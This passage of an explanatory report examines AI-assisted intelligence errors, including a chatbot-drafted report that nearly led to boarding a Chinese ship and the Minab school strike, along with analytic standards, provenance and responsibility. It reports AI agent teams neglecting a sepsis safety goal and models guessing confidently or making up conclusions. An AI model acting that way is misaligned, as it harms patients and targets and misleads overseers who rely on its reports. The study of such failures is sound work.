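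The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Within days, the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that their letter attributes the intelligence to Special Operations Command Pacific and mentions a strike on Minab, in Iran, for which an AI targeting platform had reportedly used outdated geographical data. Although Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, the letter does not confirm CNN's account,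 because it cites public reports and refers only to a "potential" AI hallucination.

On 29 October, the senior Democrats on two House committees requested a closed-door briefing on AI in military operations (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). The requested subjects included rules for keeping AI-related documents, which could determine whether anyone can still recover the analyst's question and the chatbot's answer. No inspector general appears to have published findings by early December 2026. The core of the story is probably true, because several people described the same aborted operation and nobody in government has publicly denied it. The exact sequence of events inside the analyst's office is less certain.

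### What a checker would have needed

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* attributes the error to a hallucination and says the chatbot made up its conclusion. Ellison points out that people use "hallucination" both for outputs that tools fabricate when information is incomplete and for outputs that reflect errors in the data. The chatbot may have made up its conclusion, but it might also have joined a correct manifest to an intercept about another company, much as the fusion centre joined the two Paul Webers. The table lists possible faults at each step and the evidence that would have exposed them.

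| Step | Possible fault | What a checker needed to see |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst questions the chatbot | The question assumed a nuclear cargo | The exact wording of the question |
| Chatbot combines sources | An intercept concerned another ship or buyer | The passages the chatbot used, with names and dates |
| Chatbot identifies the cargo | It misread an ordinary item, or invented one | The manifest entry, and a specialist's opinion of it |
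| AI writes the report | Doubts or qualifications disappeared | The chatbot's first answer beside the report |
| Commanders act on the report | They assumed that somebody had checked the cargo | The underlying intelligence |

The public accounts mention only one check, which officials made just before the operation. Other checks may have failed without anyone telling CNN. A supervisor may have read the report, but one who saw only the finished text could have corrected its grammar and structure without learning anything about the cargo. The check that worked used the underlying intelligence, as did the one that cleared up the Illinois pump case.

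Seeing the manifest might not have revealed the error. Many parts for nuclear equipment look like ordinary industrial goods, and people misidentify them too. In 2002 the CIA judged that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for uranium centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy doubted this, and the tubes turned out to be for artillery rockets. An officer who compared the chatbot's answer with a manifest entry for "precision tubes" might have found them consistent.

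American intelligence had made a very similar mistake about a Chinese ship without using AI. In July 1993 the United States accused the container ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks. Inspectors then searched it in the Saudi port of Dammam, with American advisers present, and found that the chemicals were not on board.

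So the 2026 case is better evidence that AI can remove work that used to give people a chance to notice errors than that it creates a new kind of error. An analyst working by hand would have handled the evidence three times, when reading the manifest, finding the intercepts and writing the report. With a chatbot, the analyst could go from a question to a finished report without handling the evidence at all. Sources told CNN that similar AI errors had happened elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, though none said how many, and that pressure for speed could lead analysts to accept a model's conclusions without enough checking, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

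### What the American standards require

American intelligence agencies already had rules that should have exposed the weakness if properly applied. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysis, and Directive 206 sets standards for citing sources. Both date from 2007, and the director of national intelligence substantially revised them in 2015.

Directive 203 requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. Under its nine standards of craft, analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources and methods, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. They should also state any assumption on which the whole argument depends. For the ship, that assumption was the identity of the cargo. A reader who had been told that a chatbot identified the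 goods and that nobody had checked them would probably have checked with someone before sending aircraft.

The directive also defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 and "almost certain" as 95 to 99. Analysts may state their confidence in the basis for a judgement, but not in the same sentence as the probability, because readers confuse the two. An analyst could judge that a cargo is very likely nuclear but have low confidence in that judgement, for example when a single poor source makes a strong claim.

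Directive 206 requires a finished report to cite its sources and describe what might affect their reliability, such as an informant's access or the age of a photograph. The citations should let a reader with the right clearance find the original material. The directive also encourages a short summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole.

These rules cover only finished analysis. Other rules apply to raw reports that pass on what a collector obtained, and it is unclear which kind the ship report was. An analyst could also cite the manifest and the intercepts, meet the formal requirements of Directive 206 and still be wrong, because neither document contained the conclusion. And a model that has learned the usual style of these reports can add "very likely" in the right place even if neither it nor an analyst has estimated a probability.

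CNN reported that the military and the intelligence agencies are adopting AI in a decentralised way, with different systems and safety procedures and no single standard for verifying AI output. Ellison adds that most analysts get little training in what AI outputs represent or how to evaluate them. Analysts may therefore know how to describe an unreliable informant but have no agreed way to describe how reliable a chatbot is.

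### Whether reviewers agree about quality

The directives work as a safeguard only if reviewers can apply them consistently. Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues tested this in *Better Together* (2019). After training and group practice, fifteen people used a scoring guide based on Directive 203 to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. A single person's ratings still had poor reliability, but averaged ratings had good to excellent reliability. The researchers recommended at least three reviewers for each report.

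The gain from averaging follows from a standard formula. If r is the reliability of one reviewer's score, on a scale where 1 means that all differences between scores reflect differences between the reports, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

If the correlation between individual reviewers' ratings (r) is 0.4, the average of three reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.87. An agency that relies on one reviewer therefore gets a judgment that depends partly on who was on duty.

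Reliability here means only that reviewers agree, and they can agree on a wrong answer. If three reviewers had read only the text of the ship report, they might all have rated it highly for clear argument and relevance to commanders, and nothing in the text would have given them reason to mark it down for accuracy. Directive 203 includes accuracy among its nine standards, but reviewers usually cannot judge it until later events or new information show whether a report was right. The experiment used invented problems, so it could not show whether highly rated reports were more often correct about real events.

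Readers also interpret the probability words differently. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 online participants statements containing the directive's terms and asked what numbers the terms meant. Without guidance, 32 per cent of answers on average matched the official range. When the range stood in brackets beside the word, 66 per cent did. Putting the official table behind a link, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, made no substantial difference. The participants were members of the public, and officials who read intelligence every day may do better, but the result suggests that a warning should be in the sentence it qualifies.

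### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that asks AI models factual questions across many subjects. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave the rate as 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort settings differ, so small gaps between models would mean little, but these gaps are large.

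A rate of 59 per cent means that, of the questions a model did not answer correctly, it answered 59 per cent wrongly and declined the rest, not that 59 per cent of all its answers were wrong. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. At Astra's rate, a model would answer about 30 of the other 50 wrongly and decline 20, so about 37 per cent of its answers would be wrong. At Argon's rate, a model would answer 2 wrongly and decline 48, so 4 per cent of its answers would be wrong. Models also differ in how many questions they can answer correctly, so a more capable model that rarely declines may give fewer wrong answers than a less capable one that often declines.

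A model can rank high on general ability and still do badly on this measure. Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second of all models on its broad index in the same month. So an agency that bought one of the strongest models could get one that guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer.

The test also covers only facts a model has to recall, whereas in the ship case the analyst's chatbot had a manifest and intercepts to work from. A model that declines to answer a question about an obscure fact might still misread a line in a document or connect two unrelated companies. Since nobody outside has identified the chatbot, the published rates cannot show how likely its mistake was.

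### Why good prose is a poor guide

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Its tone depends largely on how similar sentences usually read and on which answers people and automatic graders rewarded during training. This process does not guarantee that a well-supported claim will sound firmer than a guess.

Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that scoring often encourages models to guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. A model that is right with probability p raises its expected score by answering whenever p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). Many tests set k at 0, so even a wild guess raises the expected score. With k at 1, the model should answer only when it is more than half sure. If a false claim about a cargo is nine times as bad as missing a true one, the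 model should be more than 90 per cent sure. An agency could score models this way before buying them, but to choose k it must decide how many real shipments it is willing to miss.

People's preferences also push models towards sounding certain. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) found that language models seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the models were told to state their confidence, an average of 47 per cent of the answers they marked as confident were wrong. People relied heavily on the models' answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty, and the human ratings that companies use in training tended to penalise expressions of doubt. The models tested are now old and the error rate has probably fallen, but the preference for confident answers comes from the human raters.

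Length has a similar effect. In experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, published in 2025, people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when the answers came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Adjusting the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy, which suggests that a model's wording can help people judge its answers if developers train or instruct the model to express its confidence.

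A polished report used to be some evidence of care, because careless analysts often did not take the trouble to write well. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of sound reports and 30 per cent of unsound ones were well written. Sound reports would then be three times as likely as unsound ones to be well written. If AI drafting raised the shares to 99 and 90 per cent, they would be only 1.1 times as likely, and readers who kept the old habit would give good writing too much weight. The ship report's familiar form probably hid its weakness in this way. Schuler's account suggests that the format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

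Using AI a second time, to draft the report, made this worse. If the analyst gave the model only the first answer, the model could not check the claim about the cargo and could only organize it better. Even if the model also had the original documents, its task was to write a report, not to question the first answer. A reader could easily see two stages of work, analysis and drafting, although the drafting added no evidence.

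### Tracing each claim

Provenance is the record of where each claim in a report came from and what was done to it. A list of sources at the end gives some of this, but doesn't show which source supports which sentence. Claim-by-claim provenance gives the origin of every factual statement and records each later step, such as a translation, a match between names or an inference. Part of the record for the ship might have looked like this (the details are invented).

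| Claim | Origin | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| The ship is heading for an Iranian port | Public tracking data | The analyst copied it |
| The cargo includes "rotor assemblies" | Manifest, line 212 | Software translated it |
| The buyer works for Iran's nuclear programme | Intercepted call | The chatbot matched two company names |
| The assemblies are for uranium centrifuges | No document | The chatbot inferred it |

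The last row would have shown a commander in seconds that the operation depended on a claim only the chatbot had made. The row above it would have raised the question of whether the two company names belonged to the same firm. The record should also keep the analyst's exact question, the chatbot's full answer and the model version, since a model may answer differently on another day.

Most of this is ordinary record-keeping that software can do as the work proceeds, and the Pentagon's AI principles already require its systems to be traceable. It is harder to keep the record intact through each handover. If an analyst pastes a chatbot's answer into a second program, that program will receive the text without its history unless the two systems share a format for recording that history.

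Models can supply citations, but somebody has to check them. Nelson Liu and colleagues examined four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the generated sentences, and only 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Answers that people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. Later systems should do better, but a reader would still need to know these rates for the system in use.

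A citation can also be correct without being the reason for the claim. A model may generate an answer and then cite a document that agrees with it. Jonas Wallat and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57 per cent of citations in their test might not reflect what the model had relied on. This matters little to a reader who only wants to know whether the manifest mentions rotor assemblies, but a great deal to an investigator trying to work out why the chatbot suspected a nuclear cargo.

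Secrecy also limits the value of the links. The officer planning a boarding may lack clearance for the intercept and see only a description of it. Someone with access has to open the intercept and confirm that it supports the claim, and the record should include that person's check. The people who told CNN about the ship did not explain who had that access or why nobody used it earlier.

If a report contains 40 claims and each takes three minutes to check, a full check takes two hours, which a commander may not have. Checking only the claims that would change the decision is faster. The report on the ship had perhaps two such claims, so six minutes and a call to a nuclear specialist might have been enough. The experiment with probability words suggests that readers will not reliably look for a warning behind a link, so the sentence about the cargo should include the label "AI inference, unchecked".

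A complete record still would not show whether the sources were accurate. Curveball's claims had a clear origin, but he was lying. Smugglers also falsify manifests. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, diverted to an Italian port. It was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts in containers listed as "used machine parts". The intelligence services knew about the cargo because they had spent years penetrating the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. If they had needed the manifest to confirm the cargo, they would have let the ship through.

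## Who is responsible when a fused assessment is wrong?

A complete record of the report on the Chinese ship would show who asked the chatbot, what it answered and who approved the result. It would not settle who was responsible for the aborted boarding, because "responsible" has several senses. Someone can cause an error, deserve blame for it, be legally liable for it, or have to explain it, and in a long chain these may be different people.

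### One raid, five people

Suppose an army is looking for rockets in a town that rebels once held. At night, a corporal photographs crates in a warehouse at number 14 and misreads the damaged sign as 41. A company's software matches number 41 to an old list of rebel property. The rebels sold that building to a baker two years ago, but the software ignores the dates on such lists. The company knows this from its own tests but has not told the army. An analyst, who sees only the match, writes that rebels probably keep rockets at number 41. A reviewer signs the report without opening the dated records, despite having access to them. The commander orders a raid, and soldiers injure the baker.

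| Who | Caused the raid? | To blame? | Liable to the baker? | Has to explain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporal (collector) | Yes | Hardly, the sign was damaged | No, the state is | To an inquiry |
| Software company | Yes | Yes, it hid a known fault | Perhaps, depending on the law | Only if a contract or court requires it |
| Analyst | Yes | No, the dates were out of reach | No, the state is | To an inquiry |
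| Reviewer | Yes | Yes, the dates were within reach | No, the state is | To an inquiry |
| Commander | Yes | Probably not, after a signed review | No, the state is | To the baker and the government |

All five caused the raid, in the sense that it would not have happened without what they did, but only the company and the reviewer clearly deserve blame. The commander did little wrong but has the most to explain. Legal liability falls mainly on an employer outside the chain, because in many countries employers are liable for what their staff do at work.

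Changing one fact can change who is to blame without changing what caused the error. If the commander had given the reviewer only two minutes to approve the report, most of the reviewer's blame would pass to the commander. If nobody could have known that the program ignored dates, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, but the baker would still be owed compensation and an explanation.

### Many hands

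The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought the two usual answers distorted the idea of responsibility. The hierarchical answer holds only the person in charge responsible, so the commander resigns while the reviewer keeps signing reports. The collective answer holds the whole organisation responsible, which treats the analyst and the reviewer alike although only one of them could have found the mistake.

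Thompson preferred to judge each official personally, by whether the official's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome and whether the official acted willingly. The reviewer might deny being a real cause because any other reviewer would also have signed, but that is a poor excuse, since it would clear everyone in a careless office. To deny acting willingly, the analyst might plead ignorance, which is a good excuse if the analyst had no means of seeing the dates and no reason to suspect a problem. A subordinate might plead compulsion. An inquiry that follows Thompson's approach would therefore ask each person what they did, what they could have known and what else they could have done.

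The main objection is that a serious wrong can remain after everyone has received a fair share of blame. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. But the manslaughter prosecution of the company collapsed in 1990, because the law then required a senior individual to be personally guilty of the offence, and the court found none who was. The philosopher Philip Pettit used the case to argue that an organisation can itself be responsible, in addition to its members. Britain passed a law on corporate manslaughter in 2007.

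The same objection applies to intelligence work, because secrecy rules deliberately keep people from seeing one another's material. Five people can each validly plead ignorance that their own organisation created. Part of the answer is to judge whoever designed the arrangement, since they are personally responsible for that design. Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) discusses the design of organisations.

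Fusion centres had trouble holding people responsible for bad reports before they had AI. The Senate subcommittee that examined their draft reports in 2012 found that officials who repeatedly wrote useless or possibly unlawful reports faced no real sanction. It learned of only one official with a record of serious problems who had faced any consequence, which was another week of training. DHS normally gave these officials only about a week of training before posting them, so some could fairly have pleaded ignorance. Much of the blame would then shift to whoever decided that a week was enough.

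The officials also answered to two chains of command, and each chain can reasonably expect the other to deal with a poor performer. Reviewers in four offices had to look at the drafts, which stopped many bad reports but delayed reports by months. Each office could be criticised for letting through a report that violated somebody's rights, but no single office had to answer for a warning that arrived too late to be useful. Adding reviewers probably made the department safer from complaints about rights violations and less accountable for late warnings.

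The subcommittee's findings do not prove that the number of people involved caused the lack of sanctions. Government departments often find it hard to discipline staff even when everybody knows who made the mistake, and here the drafters were known. The problem was more a failure to impose consequences for bad reports than a failure to identify who wrote them.

### When nobody could have known

AI may add a kind of ignorance that no inquiry can trace to anyone's carelessness. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would produce harms for which nobody could justly be held responsible. He starts from the premise that responsibility requires control, meaning that a person knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives.

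With ordinary machines, the operating manual divides this control between user and maker. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle normally is responsible, because everybody knows what a lit candle does. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nothing warned the user that it might. Matthias thought that machines that learn while they work break this division. In one of his examples, an office tower's lift, which adapts to traffic by trial and error, leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The building's owner did nothing wrong. The maker could not predict what the lift would learn from its passengers, and could not remove its errors because it needs them to learn. A guarantee that 97 per cent of lifts perform nearly perfectly would not show who controlled this one.

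Matthias saw problems with the natural solution of putting a human expert in charge of checking the machine. In a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, he wrote that nobody would need the program if an expert were there to check every result. He also thought supervision impossible where a machine works too fast or has more information than its supervisor.

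When fusion software compares five billion pairs of records, analysts can't check every comparison, but they can check the few matches that would lead to a search or a raid. The program's speed therefore doesn't excuse anyone who acts on one of those matches without checking it.

Critics of the responsibility gap hold people responsible for deciding to use the machine. A dog's owner cannot predict whom it will bite but still answers for letting it loose, because the owner knew that dogs bite. Likewise, an agency that knows its software makes some false matches has chosen to run that risk, even if it cannot foresee any particular mistake. Some philosophers conclude that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, with several people answerable for the same harm. Matthias partly answered this objection by arguing that society could not do without learning machines and so had no real choice.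 That is plausible for air traffic control but much less so for a boarding or a search, since commanders and detectives can often wait an hour for someone to check by telephone.

Today's systems also fit his argument imperfectly. A language model in ordinary use does not usually change its internal settings from one question to the next, so the supplier can test the version that customers will use. But the supplier never sees the questions and documents that shape the model's answers. Because the supplier controls the model and the agency controls the question, each can say the fault arose on the other side.

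Matthias used "responsible" both for someone who should be able to explain an action and for someone who deserves resentment or praise. A person can be responsible in one sense but not the other, as the raid on the baker shows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divided the responsibility gap into four, concerning blame, the moral duty to explain one's actions to others, public accountability, and people's readiness to take care beforehand. For intelligence agencies, the gap in explanation may be more serious than the gap in blame. If nobody recorded why a program joined two records, even a commander who accepts all the blame cannot tell the baker what happened. Better records can close much of the gap in explanation without settling the philosophical dispute about blame.

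Matthias later put more weight on power than on control. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

### The person nearest the machine

If responsibility is hard to place, it may fall on whoever was closest to the error. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people misattribute responsibility to a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system's reputation, while the operator takes the blame.

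Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve opened and then jammed, so cooling water drained out. Pipes that should have brought in more water were shut because of a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor core. They concluded from other instruments that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

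Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. Elish points out that the managers had known of trouble with the clogged pipe for weeks but kept the reactor running, and that the control room's design misled the people in it. A presidential commission recognised these problems, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse. Her concept is open to challenge here, because calling someone a moral crumple zone presupposes that they deserved less blame than they received. Establishing that requires knowing how much control they had, which is the question the label was supposed to help answer. The label can also excuse people who could easily have done better.

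Elish opens her article with the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in March 2018, which illustrates the difficulty. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers attentive in a car that nearly always drove itself. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The legal outcome fits Elish's account, but there was also a good case against the driver.

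Organisations do not always blame the operator. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the navy's investigator recommended a letter of censure for one officer, but the defence secretary decided against it. An armed force may protect both its people and its equipment from blame, leaving the families of the dead with no individual or institution to hold responsible.

Elish's idea is most useful when it leads an inquiry to compare someone's duties with the time and resources they had to carry them out. Suppose an agency requires an analyst to approve 60 matches an hour, but a proper check takes ten minutes, so the analyst can check only six. Blaming the analyst for an error among the other 54 would protect whoever set the quota. An analyst who had a whole afternoon for one match and did not open the records could not blame a lack of time.

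### Blame for ignoring the software

Experiments on how outsiders assign blame come mostly from medicine and driving. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge, much as jurors would, a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. The researchers varied whether an AI had recommended standard or unusual treatment, and whether the doctor had followed its advice. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment gained no similar advantage.

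Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found a related effect with radiologists. Participants read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About three quarters sided with the patient if an AI had detected the bleed, compared with half if the AI had missed it too, although the radiologist's error was the same in both versions.

These results suggest that software changes the personal consequences of each error in intelligence analysis. An analyst who dismisses a correct alert leaves a record of having done so. Outsiders will probably be more forgiving if the software missed the threat too. An analyst who forwards a false alert can point out that the software flagged it. Analysts who want to protect themselves therefore have little reason to search where the software found nothing and a reason to forward doubtful alerts, which leads to more false alarms.

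In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described crashes to participants in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them had erred, participants blamed that one more. When both had erred, they blamed the human more. So the software's agreement may not protect an analyst from blame if the public sees the analyst as having made the final decision, which is close to what Elish described.

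In all these experiments, members of the public judged invented cases knowing that harm had followed. An agency's managers know more about the work and may have their own reasons to spare the software or the analyst. The results are therefore better evidence of the pressures from a court or the press than of what happens inside an agency.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify its most important targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), so AI-supported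 fusion was directly at issue in this case.

The Pentagon has investigated the strike, but the public knows the results only through officials who described them to journalists. The inquiry began in March, and investigators interviewed service members who took part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. The report was still unpublished on 23 October.

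According to the officials, investigators attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, gives the fullest account. The military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier, but by 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times, also identifies the missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures.

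Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about targets, the officials said. A spokesperson for Palantir, which supplies Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Investigators do not appear to have publicly established whether Maven was supposed to flag stale data.

Accounts of the AI's role differ. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. In March, unnamed sources had told Semafor that people were to blame (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though this was not a finding. These accounts can all be true, since people may have left a wrong entry in a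 database, a program may have ranked that entry highly, and a person may have approved it.

The case supports parts of all three theories. The 2019 analyst noticed and recorded the right fact, so under Thompson's approach the question of responsibility turns to whoever left the two systems unconnected and whoever had to keep the target list current. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, cites Bloomberg as reporting that staff cuts also contributed. If that is right, the people who ordered the cuts belong in the inquiry too.

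Matthias's gap, by contrast, seems a poor description of Minab, because nothing in the public accounts suggests that Maven learned something nobody could have predicted. The staff and the supplier disagreed about what the program was for. An agency can settle this in advance by stating in the manual whether the software or a named person must check the age of each entry, and then testing the software with entries known to be out of date.

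The danger Elish describes remains. An inquiry could examine only the person who approved the target and ignore the database, the supplier and the staffing decisions, or it could blame only the software and shield everybody else. Lawsuits are unlikely to settle who is responsible, because American law bars most claims against the government over combat and over injuries abroad. The government still has a duty to explain what happened, and its public record is worst on this. Officials told reporters that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, yet by 20 September the government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

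### Teams of AI agents

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when many people take part in something and each feels less responsible for it, or others find it harder to tell who is responsible. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like a fellow student having a seizure. Of those who believed they alone could hear it, 85 per cent reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others could hear it too.

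Less responsibility for each person does not always mean less help overall. If five people each had an independent 31 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent, almost the same as the chance that a person would act when alone. In a recent experiment with AI, adding people had a worse effect than this.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single AI agents with teams of nine, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27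 at $4,000 each. Even with the other 73 discharged at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

In each team, one agent managed the project and assigned parts of the program to eight others. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the other models. A test of one agent, or of one task, therefore poorly predicted how a team would behave.

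Srinivasan and colleagues then had another model read the agents' transcripts to see whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than a single agent, although they had nine chances to do so. Agents that noticed harm sometimes treated it as outside their own part of the work. The table shows the average gain over the plain team in sepsis cases caught, in percentage points, across all five models. It also shows how much of each gain remained after the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing.

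| Arrangement | Gain over plain team | Gain left | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers and had the duty to make the whole system safe and the authority to change anyone's work. The safety document, which the manager wrote at the start, seems to have made each agent more cautious in its own part. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy. Chance could explain the gain from the group chat.

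The remedies that failed are just as relevant to intelligence agencies. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Requiring agents to report their concerns to the manager did not work either. Neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, which is roughly what an agency does when it declares that accuracy is everyone's job.

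There are reasons for caution about the explanation. The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have made it more likely to see neglect in bad runs, even though it had to quote evidence for every judgement. On the news task, the same behaviours explained part of the gap for only one model. The researchers tested only Claude models, and their agents wrote software instead of assessing intelligence. Agents that stay within their assigned task are also doing something people usually want, since an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work uninvited can cause harm.

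Suppose a fusion centre uses one agent to match names, another to search travel records and a third to draft the report. If none of them is assigned to check whether the two Paul Webers are the same man, the experiment suggests that adding more agents will not by itself make that check more likely. A lead agent with access to the original records and the authority to stop the report probably would. The safety score in the sepsis task counted only missed patients, and a lead agent similarly instructed only to avoid missing threats would tend to push a fusion centre towards false alarms. It should therefore have to justify the alerts it raises as well as those it drops.

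Appointing such an agent assigns the checking but leaves nobody accountable, because a program cannot bear consequences. Weber could complain only to a person, so the centre would also have to name someone who answers for what the lead agent approves and has enough time to review it.

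## Does holding analysts accountable reduce error, and what do the rules require?

A fusion centre that makes someone accountable for its AI system presumably hopes that this person will check more carefully. Experiments show that accountability can make people more careful, but it can also make them defend a bad judgement, ignore good advice, or avoid only the kind of mistake that last got somebody into trouble.

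### When people expect to answer for a decision

Early research on automation bias used simulated cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for the others.

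In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability would reduce such errors. They told some students in a simulated flight task that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who were not held accountable.

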